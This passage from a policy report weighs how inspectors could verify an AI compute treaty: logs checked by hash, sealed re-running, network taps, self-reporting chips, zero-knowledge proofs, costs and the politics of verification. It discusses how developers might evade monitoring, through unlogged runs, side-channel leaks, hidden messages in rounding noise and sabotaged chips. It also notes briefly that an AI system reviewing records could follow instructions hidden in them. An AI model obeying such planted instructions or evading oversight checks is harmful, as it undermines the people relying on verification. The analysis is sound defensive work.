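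- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that what it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway.

Managed access has not had a full test. The OPCW carried out about 240 routine industrial inspections a year before the COVID-19 pandemic, but no member has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how far a guilty host could use the rules to hide violations. American law lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds, although the Chemical Weapons Convention gives no such right.

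American officials doubted that the chemical rules would suit biology. Dando and Whitby (2025) report that when Mahley looked back in 2010 on the decision, one concern was that many people had treated the chemical convention as a model.

AI data centres share some features that made chemical inspections acceptable. The largest are few and recognisable, and their owners depend on imported chips or foreign customers, so an agreement could restrict that trade to members. Inspectors could count covered servers, check a random selection and measure the site's power use without looking at a screen.

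A chemical inspector can test for a banned substance without learning how a company makes its legal products. At a data centre, however, the evidence of what a model is and how it was trained is in the code, data and weights, which the company wants to keep secret. If the host logged off the computers, it would hide any violation along with the trade secrets. Inspectors would need a similarly restricted test that shows only whether a training run broke the rules.

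## Can compliance be proved without revealing models, data or military work?

The INF Treaty let inspectors check for banned missiles without full access to missile plants. Scher and colleagues describe how inspectors could monitor the perimeter and gates of former missile plants for 13 years. They could weigh any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, and sometimes x-ray it, but they could not enter the plant or look inside the vehicle. The banned SS-20 missile looked the same from the outside as the permitted SS-25. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), experts told the two apart with a detector that picked up the neutrons their warheads emitted.

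Monitoring the gates of missile plants worked because a missile is too big to leave any other way. But an AI model can be sent out of a data centre through a cable in minutes, and the same chips can do both permitted and forbidden work.

Suppose a company tells foreign inspectors, "this cluster ran only approved inference and trained nothing". Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, gives a similar example in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026). To confirm the claim, inspectors have to establish that the logged jobs are what the company says they are and that the chips did no unlogged work. Most methods help with only one of these.

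### What can cables and power meters show?

The draft treaty's option of slowing the connections between chips to hamper training is the least revealing approach. Inspectors could examine the cables and switches without seeing a model, a customer's data or even a log.

However, developers are learning to train over slower connections. According to MIRI's summary, a 2026 paper by Robi Rahman simulated training runs spread over many small, linked groups of chips and found that a developer could exceed 10^26 FLOP this way with less than $4 billion of hardware. A state or a leading company could afford that, so slow cables would make forbidden training more expensive but not rule it out.

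Power meters also reveal little secret information. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates how much hidden computing could escape notice if inspectors compared a site's electricity use with what its declared jobs should need. If the inspectors also re-ran those jobs to measure their energy use, and could rely on several assumptions about the hardware, the upper limit on hidden computing would be about a twentieth of the limit from a meter alone. But the paper states that no verifier can do this today.

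Inspectors could check the site's cables and meters in person without any new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that such visits take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

### How can inspectors check a log they may not read?

Inspectors can check a log without reading it by using hashes. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. If anyone changes the file, the hash changes too, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash alone. Cankaya (2026), in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, proposes a procedure that works roughly like this:

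1. While the cluster is running, the inspectors receive hashes of its records. The company keeps the records themselves.
2. The inspectors later choose some of the hashes at random.
3. The company enters the matching records into a sealed facility inside its own data centre. Computers there confirm that the records still produce the same hashes, then run the jobs again with the model that the company named.
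4. The facility reports that the jobs passed, or gives the hashes of those that failed.

The company can't alter a record after learning which ones the inspectors chose, because they already have the hash.

Neither side would trust a facility full of the other's computers. Cankaya would therefore install at least three computers from different supply chains, including one that the company trusts, one that the inspectors trust and one that a third party trusts. Nothing would leave the facility unless they all reached the same result. Both sides would still have to trust the guards and some simple optical parts, such as glass splitters that copy a signal and links that carry data in only one direction. They could examine these parts under a microscope.

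The fast AI chips that re-run the jobs don't have to be trustworthy. They receive the inputs but not the company's reported output, so a compromised chip could not simply repeat it.

Nuclear specialists have developed similar tests for warheads. A system called CIVET, which Cankaya cites, analyses sensor data from a warhead and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passed. Sweany, Marleau and colleagues demonstrated an imaging system that can confirm a match or detect a mismatch while protecting sensitive details of the object's shape (*Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*, 2025).

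For AI, the second run should produce exactly the same output as the first. This is difficult because chips round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. If inspectors tolerated small differences, a company could blame a false record on rounding, or hide messages in the differences. Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that most of this variation isn't random. If the company records details such as the type of chip, the software version and how many requests the chip processed together, another computer can reproduce the output exactly, even on different hardware.

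One commenter on Cankaya's proposal objected that a company would have to freeze all its software or keep proving that each update was still reproducible. Cankaya replied that widely used inference software already gives repeatable results. The commenter accepted this for inference but not for training, and Cankaya also thinks inspectors should probably start with inference. For now, then, inspectors could more easily check a company's claim that it runs only approved inference than a claim that it trained a model in an approved way.

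An "approved" job could mean one that runs an approved model or one that serves an approved purpose. Checking the model is a simple comparison, but deciding whether a customer used it to design a weapon takes judgement. Scher and Thiergart suggest that AI systems could read the sensitive records and release only a harmless conclusion, and estimate that developing them would take one to four years. Such a system could make mistakes or follow instructions hidden in the records.

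### How many jobs must inspectors check?

Inspectors can catch a large violation by checking a tiny share of the log. Suppose the company divides its log into segments that each represent the same amount of computing, and a fraction f of them are false. If the inspectors re-run n segments chosen at random, the formula used earlier for random visits to buildings gives the probability that they catch at least one false segment:

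1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the segments are false, the probability that 300 random segments are all genuine is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of catching the company. If only 0.1% are false, 300 checks give them a 26% chance, and they need about 3,000 checks to reach 95%. These chances hardly depend on the length of the log, as long as it is much longer than the sample.

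The size of the site matters when the limit is a fixed number of FLOP. At a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP would take up only about 0.4% of a month's log, and inspectors would need about 780 checks that month for a 95% chance of catching it. If the company spread the run over a year, the chance of catching it in the first month would fall to about 22%, but inspectors who kept making 780 checks a month would still have a 95% chance of catching it by the end of the year.

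These figures assume that a check always exposes a false segment. If it did so only half the time, the chance of 300 checks catching a 1% violation would fall from 95% to 78%. Honest segments may also fail because of a software bug or a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory. If one honest segment in a thousand failed, 780 checks a month would produce about nine false alarms a year at each site. A cheater could then dismiss a real failure as another fault, which is why exact re-running matters.

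Sampling is far less useful for detecting individual forbidden requests. A hidden training run leaves false records throughout the log, whereas someone seeking help with a pathogen might need only a few answers out of billions.

### What if the company leaves a job out of the log?

Random checks of the log can't reveal a training run that the company never recorded. To find one, inspectors need an independent record of what entered and left the cluster.

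*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that copies the traffic on each link into or out of a cluster, hashes it and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. It also removes features of the traffic that could carry hidden messages. In Cankaya's larger system, the sealed facility can then check whether the incoming requests and the approved model account for the outgoing traffic. The company could still train a model inside the cluster, but if it sent the weights out or used the new model to answer customers, the traffic would no longer match the declared work.

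Inspectors could also erase anything the company had hidden in the chips' memory by filling it with random data. To check that the data was there, they would ask for randomly chosen pieces of it. The company could answer quickly enough only if the memory held the data, which would leave no room for anything else. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers, and hours for their built-in drives. A hidden training run would lose its progress unless the company had saved a copy elsewhere.

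A company might also try to get information past the taps through radio signals or power lines. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to keep such leaks below a few kilobits per second than to stop them completely. At one kilobit per second, leaking DeepSeek-V3's weights would take about 170 years. But the same leak could carry more than 3,000 pages of text a day, which could still be useful to someone secretly running a model for research.

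Even a tiny leak from the sealed facility could do serious damage, because the inspectors' computers there handle the company's secrets. A leak of one kilobit per second could carry a 256-bit encryption key in about a quarter of a second. The facility therefore needs stricter protection than the rest of the data centre, although it might be as small as three server racks.

Stock exchanges and telecom companies already use network taps, but the version for an AI agreement needs more work. Nobody has yet built the traffic filter as a fixed circuit without software, and the links between chips in a training cluster carry so much data that inspectors would probably have to sample them. The taps also can't detect chips in an undeclared building.

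### Could the chips report on themselves?

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can monitor all data entering and leaving the chip. This "guarantee processor" would sign statements about the chip's work with a secret key. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase the key and could also destroy the chip.

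The processors could combine their records before reporting. Inspectors might then learn that a set of chips had never been used to train a model with more than an agreed number of FLOP, without learning the size of any permitted run. That is close to the claim that the cluster "trained nothing", and nobody would have to read the company's log. The same hardware could report a model's test score without revealing the model, or enforce rules by blocking forbidden work.

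Both sides would have to trust the guarantee processor, so Petrie and colleagues want its design open to inspection and its supply chain monitored. Cankaya doubts this would be enough for rival states. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the distribution of chemicals in its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Cankaya also points out that nuclear specialists spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

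Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their proposal is technically feasible, but they expect early versions to sacrifice some security and limit how complex the rules can be. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that robust mechanisms of this kind would take two to five years to develop. They think retrofitting existing chips might take one or two years if inspectors were already tracking them.

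Cankaya's system seems better suited to a first agreement because it works with existing chips and lets each side rely on its own computers. Chips that report on themselves could later replace some of the guards and sealed facilities, if both sides came to trust them.

### Could mathematics replace the sealed facility?

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers used in it. An AI company would first give inspectors a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights, which is similar to a hash. It could then prove that this model had produced a particular recorded output. Inspectors' computers would never handle the weights or customer data, which could make the method especially attractive for military work.

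The main obstacle is the computing time each proof takes. Cankaya reports that zkLLM, a proof system, needed 803 seconds on one AI chip to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. In Cankaya's hypothetical fleet of 200,000 chips answering 17 billion requests a day, those proofs would cover about one request in 1.6 million. If every proof succeeded, inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests, roughly the work of 56 chips, had broken the rules.

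Cankaya expects a model 100 times larger to need 10 times as much computing per proof, so the same number of proofs would occupy 1,000 chips, or 0.5% of the fleet. That estimate extrapolates far from the models researchers have tested. Nobody has yet combined zero-knowledge proofs with an exact reproduction of the rounding in AI chips.

Some newer methods are much faster or can prove other claims. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reduces proving time from minutes to milliseconds by testing statistical patterns in a model's internal calculations, but it covers only inference. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a way to prove that a model reached a stated score on a public test without revealing anything more about its weights to the auditor. Neither method would show that the chips had done no other work, so inspectors would still need network taps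 or some other way to account for the chips' time.

The table compares the main methods as they stood in 2026.

| Method | What inspectors learn | What stays hidden | What both sides must trust | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow connections and power meters | Cable layout and total power use | Models, data and individual jobs | The meters, the seals and assumptions about algorithms | Inspections possible now; tight limits on hidden work not yet possible |
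| Sealed re-running | Whether sampled jobs match their records | The contents of the jobs | Guards and simple optical parts; each side uses its own computers | Components and pilots |
| Network taps | Hashes of the traffic | The traffic itself | Guards, the wiring and simple optical parts | Commercial taps exist; secure version unfinished |
| Signed reports from chips | Whether the chips followed an agreed rule | Code, weights and exact amounts of computing | The chip, its enclosure and its manufacturer | Early forms exist; robust versions years away |
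| Zero-knowledge proofs | Whether a stated calculation is correct | The private numbers in it | The mathematics and the software that implements it | Works for small models; expensive for large ones |

### What are the 2026 pilots testing?

Amodo is building a pilot that re-runs work from a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot combines network taps with DiFR, a method that compares the original output with the output of a second run and allows for small numerical differences. The firm is also working on power analysis and on ways to erase a chip's memory.

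Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted verification equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the equipment, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This should produce more credible evidence than a developer testing its own equipment, since the developer might avoid the most damaging attacks.

Amodo described both projects as still under way in 2026. A successful test on a few racks would show that the equipment works on real chips, but not that inspectors could guard and monitor a site with 100,000 chips. The field is also small. Just over 100 researchers and engineers attended a May 2026 workshop on how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI without full access, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

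### Can the answers themselves reveal secrets?

Daley argues that an agreement needs "filterability", because an inspectors' promise to ignore secrets isn't enough. Inspectors should be able to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to verify what they collected, kept and disclosed.

Daley cites recent research that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks. This shows that researchers can test for leaks, but Daley warns that it doesn't establish that sensitive information can be filtered out across a whole agreement against a hostile state. Tests would also have to cover what inspectors could learn from repeated questions and combining sources.

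Repeated questions can reveal a lot even if each answer is only yes or no. Suppose inspectors know that a training run used between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP, and may ask whether it exceeded a threshold of their choice. Each answer can halve the remaining range on a logarithmic scale, so after 10 questions they would know the size of the run to within about 1%. An agreement can prevent this by fixing the questions in advance, so that inspectors may ask only whether the run exceeded the legal limit.

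Information can also leak from the way a system operates. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a zero-knowledge system for commercial AI services, still makes model updates and declared outages public. It does not publish a running count of requests, because that would show how busy the service was. The outage records are the sort of data that Daley fears a rival could combine with other sources.

A malicious inspector could also send information by deliberately making a computer in the sealed facility fail. Each failure could reveal one bit, so Cankaya would have the parties investigate if failures exceeded a set limit.

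One of Daley's worries is that better AI could later extract secrets from stored inspection data. Hash-based systems reduce this risk because the inspectors store the hashes and the results, while the company keeps the records. But the company has to keep its records available, or be able to reproduce them, for as long as inspectors may ask to check them, and those records become a target for hackers.

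AI has made computer systems easier to attack, because models can search for flaws that once took skilled people much longer to find. An attacker can also practise on a secret copy of the inspection equipment. To limit this risk, Cankaya would keep the most sensitive devices very simple and make attackers defeat several different ones at once. One research prototype that checks a computer's output before release has only 3,543 lines of hardware code, so it is feasible to check its design mathematically, but the software that re-runs AI models is far more complicated.

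### Who would see the results under the draft treaty?

The draft by Scher and colleagues repeatedly promises confidentiality. Its technical body must take precautions to protect commercial and state secrets, and inspectors on a challenge inspection must take "absolute care" to report only what matters to the agreement. Special arrangements for sensitive sites may include less access for foreign inspectors.

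These promises conflict with the rule in Article X that the technical body must give the United States and China all its information unfiltered. Read literally, the rule covers even the training code that developers must submit before a monitored run. American and Chinese developers could therefore end up giving their methods to each other's governments. Confidentiality rules would still stop the technical body from publishing the code or giving it to other countries, but developers would be most worried about these two governments.

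Article X creates a more serious problem for informants. It requires the technical body to protect whistleblowers' identities and disclose them only when strictly necessary. But if a Chinese engineer reported a secret data centre, the clause on unfiltered information would appear to require the body to send that report to Beijing. Intelligence agencies would have a similar reason to hold back evidence, because whatever Washington gave the technical body about a Chinese site would also go to China.

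Privacy-preserving methods could let both countries judge compliance for themselves while keeping most secrets from the technical body. If the body received only hashes and the results of agreed tests, it could share everything it had without revealing a model or a customer's data.

This would not protect whistleblowers or intelligence sources, whose reports must contain details investigators can use. The draft needs an explicit exception for them. The technical body could tell both governments that it had credible grounds to inspect a site, while a small group of its staff kept the source's identity secret.

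## What would enforcement cost, and who would pay?

Enforcing an AI agreement would involve four kinds of cost, some of which never appear in an inspectorate's budget: running the inspectorate, equipping data centres and chips, the value of AI work that developers delay or give up, and the losses of states that impose penalties. Existing inspectorates are a reasonable guide to the first, but estimates of the other three depend on rough assumptions. Methods that protect secrets make inspections easier to accept but more expensive, because they require guards, sealed facilities and several sets of computers.

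### What do nuclear and chemical inspections cost?

In 2023 the IAEA had €190 million (about $205 million) for nuclear safeguards, including €28 million from outside its regular budget. The OPCW's inspectorate is much smaller. The figures for its 2026 budget come from a decision by its members (OPCW, 2025), and the number of inspectors comes from Andersson Sundén and colleagues.

| | IAEA safeguards, 2023 | OPCW, 2026 |
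|---|---|---|
| Budget for verification | €190 million | €33 million, out of €83 million in total |
| Staff | 848, including inspectors, analysts and technicians | About 100 inspectors, plus other staff |
| Inspections | 3,136 at nuclear sites | 210 planned at industrial sites |
| Average cost | €61,000 per inspection, or €139,000 for each of 1,367 sites | Up to €158,000 per industrial inspection |

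These averages include much more than the cost of the visits. The IAEA also maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras in 2023 and received data remotely from 165 facilities. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) allocates about a third of the €171 million for nuclear verification to instruments, laboratories and computer systems. The OPCW average is too high because the same €33 million also pays for other verification work, such as inspections of declared weapons.

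Adding an inspection is much cheaper. The OPCW plans 31 more industrial inspections in 2027 than in 2026, and its verification budget rises by just under €1 million. If the whole increase pays for those extra inspections, each costs about €31,000.

An AI inspectorate would probably spend more per site than the IAEA, because large data centres need continuous monitoring. It would also have to keep changing its methods. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedures from 1997 still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

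### Could an inspectorate afford AI engineers?

Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000–$130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Senior frontier AI engineers may earn $500,000–$3 million. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have fewer well-paid alternatives in the private sector, but AI companies would want to hire many of the people an AI inspectorate needed.

If the new inspectorate had as many staff as IAEA safeguards and a tenth of them were senior AI engineers, it would employ 85 such engineers. They would cost about $43 million a year at $500,000 each, or $255 million at $3 million each. The higher figure is more than the IAEA's entire safeguards budget.

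Most of the work doesn't require top engineers. Technicians can count chips, check seals and maintain cameras, and computers can re-run sampled jobs. The inspectorate would need its best engineers to design the tests and work out how a developer might defeat them. Some engineers, perhaps including signatories of the petition to slow AI development, would accept lower pay because they believed in the work.

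Keeping these engineers could be harder than hiring them. The OPCW limits inspectors to seven years of service, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a loss of expertise. An AI inspector with a fixed departure date might also hesitate to offend a future employer. A ban on joining the inspected companies would reduce that conflict of interest, but the inspectorate would have to offer higher pay or a longer career. Borrowing engineers from AI companies would be cheaper, but those companies' rivals would have good reason to object.

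### What would it cost to equip the data centres?

Harack and colleagues write that some agreements could rely on existing hardware, while others would need major investment in verification devices and a neutral data centre. They don't estimate the total cost, but they expect early research to reduce it.

At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents would cost roughly $630 billion. This is probably too high for the chips alone, because newer chips cost less for the same performance, but it leaves out buildings and power supplies. Verification equipment would cost about $6 billion if it added 1% to that total, and about $32 billion if it added 5%. Either sum is far larger than an inspectorate's annual budget.

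The cost of enforcement depends more on the choice of equipment than on the number of inspectors. If existing chips could stay in use, a developer might need only network taps, cameras and a few racks of trusted computers. If the agreement required new security features inside every chip, developers would have to replace their existing chips early or wait for them to wear out. Waiting is cheaper, but it leaves less secure chips in use for years.

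According to Scher and Thiergart, slowing the connections between chips would be relatively easy but could hamper services that move a lot of data, such as video generation. The cheapest equipment might therefore burden customers more than pricier equipment would.

### How much AI work would be lost?

Checks that use computing time could slow even permitted work. If chips last five years, the world's stock of them loses about $126 billion of its purchase value a year. A procedure that occupied the chips for 1% of the time would therefore waste about $1.3 billion of hardware a year, six times the IAEA's safeguards budget. The lost profits could be higher.

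Mistaken halts would also be expensive. In the earlier example, a single test produced about 60 false alarms a year across 100 data centres. If each alarm stopped 100,000 H100-equivalents for two days, the idle hardware would cost about $205 million a year, as much as the IAEA spends on safeguards. Requiring two independent tests to agree would cut the number of false alarms to three a year and the cost to about $10 million. Better testing could therefore save far more than it cost.

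The biggest loss would be the benefits of better models that were never trained, which might have included new medicines or more productive workers. No reliable estimate of this loss exists, but the world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, so losing even 0.1% of that would cost over $100 billion. A notification rule would cause almost none of this loss, while the draft treaty's low training limit could cause a great deal of it.

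Savings would offset some of this loss. If a company buys chips only because its rivals are buying them, a cap that stops all of them saves money without changing who leads. If the agreement prevented a disaster, the avoided damage would also offset the loss. Governments that disagree about the danger of AI will therefore disagree about whether enforcement has a net cost.

### How does this compare with spending on AI?

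Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together invested roughly $400 billion in 2025, much of it in data centres. The IAEA's safeguards budget is about 0.05% of that.

Suppose an AI inspectorate cost $1 billion a year, five times as much as nuclear safeguards. Suppose also that verification equipment added 1% to the four companies' investment and checks used 1% of the world's computing time. The total would be about $6 billion a year, or 1.6% of what the four companies invested. If the equipment added 5% instead, the total would be about $22 billion, or 5.6%.

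The AI industry could afford either amount. The inspectorate would still be expensive by arms control standards, since $1 billion is more than the IAEA's whole annual budget. Neither total includes the value of models that nobody trained or the losses caused by penalties.

### Why do lower limits cost more?

Koopmanschap and Barten note that enforcement gets more expensive as the compute threshold falls, because more actors can break the agreement. The size of the world's chip stock limits how many sites inspectors might have to cover:

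largest possible number of sites = total number of chips / chips in the smallest site covered

The table below applies this to 20.2 million H100-equivalents and uses the IAEA's average of about $150,000 per site.

| Smallest site covered (H100-equivalents) | Largest possible number of sites | Yearly cost at $150,000 per site |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 202 | $30 million |
| 10,000 | 2,020 | $300 million |
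| 1,000 | 20,200 | $3 billion |
| 100 | 202,000 | $30 billion |
| 16 | 1.3 million | $190 billion |

The real number of sites would be lower in every row, because many chips are in sites far bigger than the minimum. The cost per site would be well above $150,000 a year at a huge data centre with continuous monitoring. It should be lower at a small one, where nobody would spend $150,000 a year inspecting 16 chips that cost $500,000 to buy.

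The draft treaty avoids most of this expense by making owners move their chips into monitored facilities. If all the chips were in 500 sites, and each site cost ten times as much to monitor as the average nuclear site, monitoring would cost $750 million a year. Universities and small companies would bear more of the burden, since they would have to move their chips or rent computing from someone else.

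Moving declared chips doesn't reduce the cost of looking for hidden ones. Parshall's estimates imply about 2,600 random visits a year in the United States to find a secret run of 10^26 FLOP, but more than 110,000 to find one of 10^24. At the IAEA's average cost per inspection, the first search would cost about $170 million a year and the second over $7 billion. Checking an ordinary American building should cost much less than inspecting a nuclear plant abroad, but searching for 10^24 FLOP runs would still require 42 times as many visits.

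Better algorithms also raise costs. If the threshold had to fall to a third of its previous level each year to keep prohibiting the same capabilities, the maximum number of sites would rise 27-fold in three years, even if nobody made another chip. Scher and Thiergart add that developers could combine several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips for one large run, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres even under a high limit.

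### What happens when enforcement is too expensive?

When inspections are expensive, governments often do fewer of them. The OPCW, for example, planned only 210 industrial inspections for 2026, down from 241 per year before the pandemic, under a budget that did not keep up with inflation. India asked the organisation to restore the old number and look for savings in administration instead (*Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027*, 2025). It had already argued that 241 inspections would fit within the same budget limit, so the cut was partly a choice about priorities.

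The IAEA faces similar pressure. Its members rejected a budget that would have kept pace with inflation, so it cut €51 million from its plans for 2026 and 2027. The EU expects safeguards to need more money as the amount of nuclear material and the number of facilities grow.

An inspectorate can save money by concentrating on the most dangerous sites. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes a revised method that focuses more on the quickest routes to a bomb and the most sensitive material. Under this method, almost all the states concerned could expect the same number of inspections or fewer, and the agency stayed within its existing resources. An AI inspectorate could likewise focus mostly on sites that could finish a forbidden run within days.

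Cutting checks at those sites to save money would be a mistake because it would make violations harder to deter. In the earlier example, 780 checks a month gave inspectors a 95% chance of finding a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP at a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents. With half as many checks, the chance falls to 78%. If other states can take away everything the violator gained, the extra penalty needed to deter a violation rises from about 5% of the gain to 28%.

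Harsher penalties usually cost the punishers more, which makes the threat less credible. An embargo on AI chips, for instance, takes sales from the companies that make them. In April 2025 the United States began requiring licences to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for stock and orders it no longer needed, and missed another $2.5 billion in sales. In July, the US government said it would allow the exports again. Nvidia's losses were one possible reason, and another was that the government was bargaining with China over rare-earth metals. The licence requirement was an export control rather than a penalty under a treaty, but it shows roughly how much one company can lose from restrictions on one product.

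These losses would be uneven. A chip embargo would hurt the United States, Taiwan and South Korea far more than countries that make no chips, although all would benefit if it deterred dangerous AI. Each supplier would be tempted to let the others stop selling first. Members could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance to share the losses. Article 50 of the UN Charter gives a state that suffers special economic problems from carrying out Security Council sanctions only the right to consult the Council about them.

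Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more reliable ways to check what chips are doing would make monitoring cheaper and let permitted work continue, which would make governments more willing to join.

### Who should pay?

International inspectorates get most of their money from member states. The OPCW expects about €80 million from them in 2026, shared out on a scale based largely on national income. Under the UN's current scale, the United States pays 22% and China about 20%. A similar arrangement for AI would favour the companies whose data centres need inspecting, because taxpayers would cover the cost, even in countries with hardly any AI chips.

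State contributions are also easy to withhold. The EU warned that €124.2 million in contributions to the IAEA was still outstanding, nearly a third of the total due for 2025. At the OPCW, 32 states were in arrears. Late payment by the United States or China would especially damage an AI inspectorate, because each would provide a large share of its money and contain many of the sites it inspects. Under the draft treaty, either country could also veto a budget increase.

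Voluntary contributions can cover budget shortfalls, but they give donors influence over which work gets done. The IAEA's regular budget provides €7 million for nuclear security in 2026, while another €43 million of planned work depends on finding donors. The OPCW wants voluntary contributions to pay for most of its work in Syria. If an AI inspectorate relied on donors for investigations, an accused government could claim that its rivals had bought the result.

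A levy on new chips would be easy to collect because so few companies make them. A levy on chips and other data-centre equipment, set at 0.5% of the $400 billion that the four companies invested, would raise $2 billion a year. Its revenue would grow with the number of chips to monitor. But it would favour countries and companies that already owned large stocks, and would make smuggling slightly more profitable. If the agreement halted chip production, the levy would raise nothing, but inspectors would still have to monitor the existing chips.

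The remaining option is to charge the operators of data centres. The chemical convention set a precedent by having states reimburse some of the cost of verifying their declared weapons and former weapons factories. These payments are now tiny, at about €248,000 for 2026. A charge on operators would encourage them to build sites that are easy to inspect. The money should go into a common fund, so that no company could choose or pay its own inspectors.

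| Source of money | Whom it favours | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| State contributions | AI companies | Governments can pay late or freeze the budget |
| Voluntary contributions | States that prefer not to pay | Donors can influence priorities |
| Levy on new chips | Owners of existing chips | Revenue disappears if production stops |
| Flat charge per site | Operators of very large sites | Small operators have more reason to hide |
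| Charge per chip | Small operators | Revenue depends on a few large companies |

A flat charge of $150,000 per site would be about 0.5% of the value of the chips at a site with 1,000 H100s, but only 0.005% at one with 100,000. A charge per chip would be fairer, with an extra fee for sites that are unusually difficult to inspect.

Combining several sources of funding would be safer than relying on one. Operators could pay a charge per chip to cover their own equipment and routine monitoring, while states paid for investigations and the search for hidden sites. The inspectorate would also need a large reserve. The OPCW aims to keep €8–9 million for cash shortages, enough for about five weeks of its spending. An AI inspectorate with a full year's reserve could keep working while a government that disliked its findings withheld payment.

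## Who has to accept an agreement, and what would persuade them?

Even a well-funded inspection agency would miss some violations. Arms control specialists call verification adequate when political leaders are willing to accept the remaining uncertainty. Engineers can estimate the chance of catching a hidden training run, but political leaders have to decide whether a 90% chance, for example, is high enough.

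### Three inspections or seven?

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would need to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year. The United States had once wanted 20 and was now asking for seven. As Daley points out, the two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground.

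Neither number came from a scientific calculation. Suppose instruments recorded 50 ambiguous tremors in a year, and one of them was really a test. Three random inspections would have had a 6% chance of finding it, and seven would have had a 14% chance. If ten of the tremors were tests, three inspections would have had about a 50% chance of finding at least one, and seven about an 81% chance. Real inspectors would have done better by picking the most suspicious tremors. But a government that feared a single secret test would probably have rejected both numbers, while one that feared only a long series of tests might have accepted either.

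Daley draws here on the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, who wrote a history of disputes over verifying nuclear agreements. Evidence narrows the range of reasonable answers, because instruments have known limits and evasion has drawbacks, but politicians choose within that range and can exploit the uncertainty. Opponents of a full test ban emphasised cavity decoupling, which means muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. A 1966 American experiment in a Mississippi salt dome showed that this could work, reducing the seismic signal about 70-fold. However, a cheater would also have had to dig the cavity in secret and keep radioactive gas from escaping, which opponents assumed would be easy and supporters assumed would be hard.

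Monitoring had improved greatly by 1996, when countries concluded the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which provided for 321 monitoring stations around the world and inspections of suspicious sites. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999. Only 48 senators voted in favour, 19 short of the two-thirds majority it needed. Opponents argued that very small tests could escape detection, and that the United States might need to test its ageing warheads. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty and six former defence secretaries opposed it, although they were all judging the same monitoring system. Party loyalty mattered too. All but four Republicans voted against the treaty, after their leaders had scheduled the vote at about two weeks' notice.

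### How doubt can feed on itself

Daley thinks an AI agreement could fall into a feedback loop. Suppose China fears that American inspectors will learn how its armed forces use data centres, so it offers only a yes-or-no report from each site. The reports leave some doubt about compliance. American senators and officials who dislike the agreement cite that doubt and demand stronger proof, which would require the more detailed records that China was afraid to hand over.

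In Coe and Vaynman's model, the access an agreement needs depends only on what each state would gain or lose by cheating. The loop Daley describes is worse because domestic opponents can keep raising the amount of access required. Better technology doesn't necessarily help, because AI that finds more evidence of cheating in a set of records can also find more secrets in them, so the inspected state may respond by sharing less.

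The loop is an argument rather than a measured effect, and governments have sometimes escaped it. For example, the United States dropped its demand for unlimited inspections in the missile talks of the 1980s. Each side has a reason to demand less if both have to accept the same inspections.

Some doubts also concern real defects. A senator could reasonably object that a small undeclared cluster could eventually exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. The objection would be much weaker against a limit of 10^26 FLOP, because a violator would have to hide and coordinate more than a hundred such clusters to reach it within two years.

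Daley expects some objections to be presented as engineering requirements but intended to kill the agreement. Negotiators could expose these by asking objectors which violation worries them, how large it is, and what chance of detection would satisfy them. An objector who raises the required chance of detection whenever engineers reach it probably objects to something else.

Daley also suggests testing the doubts before people can exploit them politically. Both sides would agree in advance on what a cheater could do, disclose who was paying for the tests, and have independent teams repeat them. A panel with security clearance could study the most sensitive methods of evasion and publish only its conclusions and margins of error. This would only work if both governments trusted the panel.

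### What did anyone sign in 2026?

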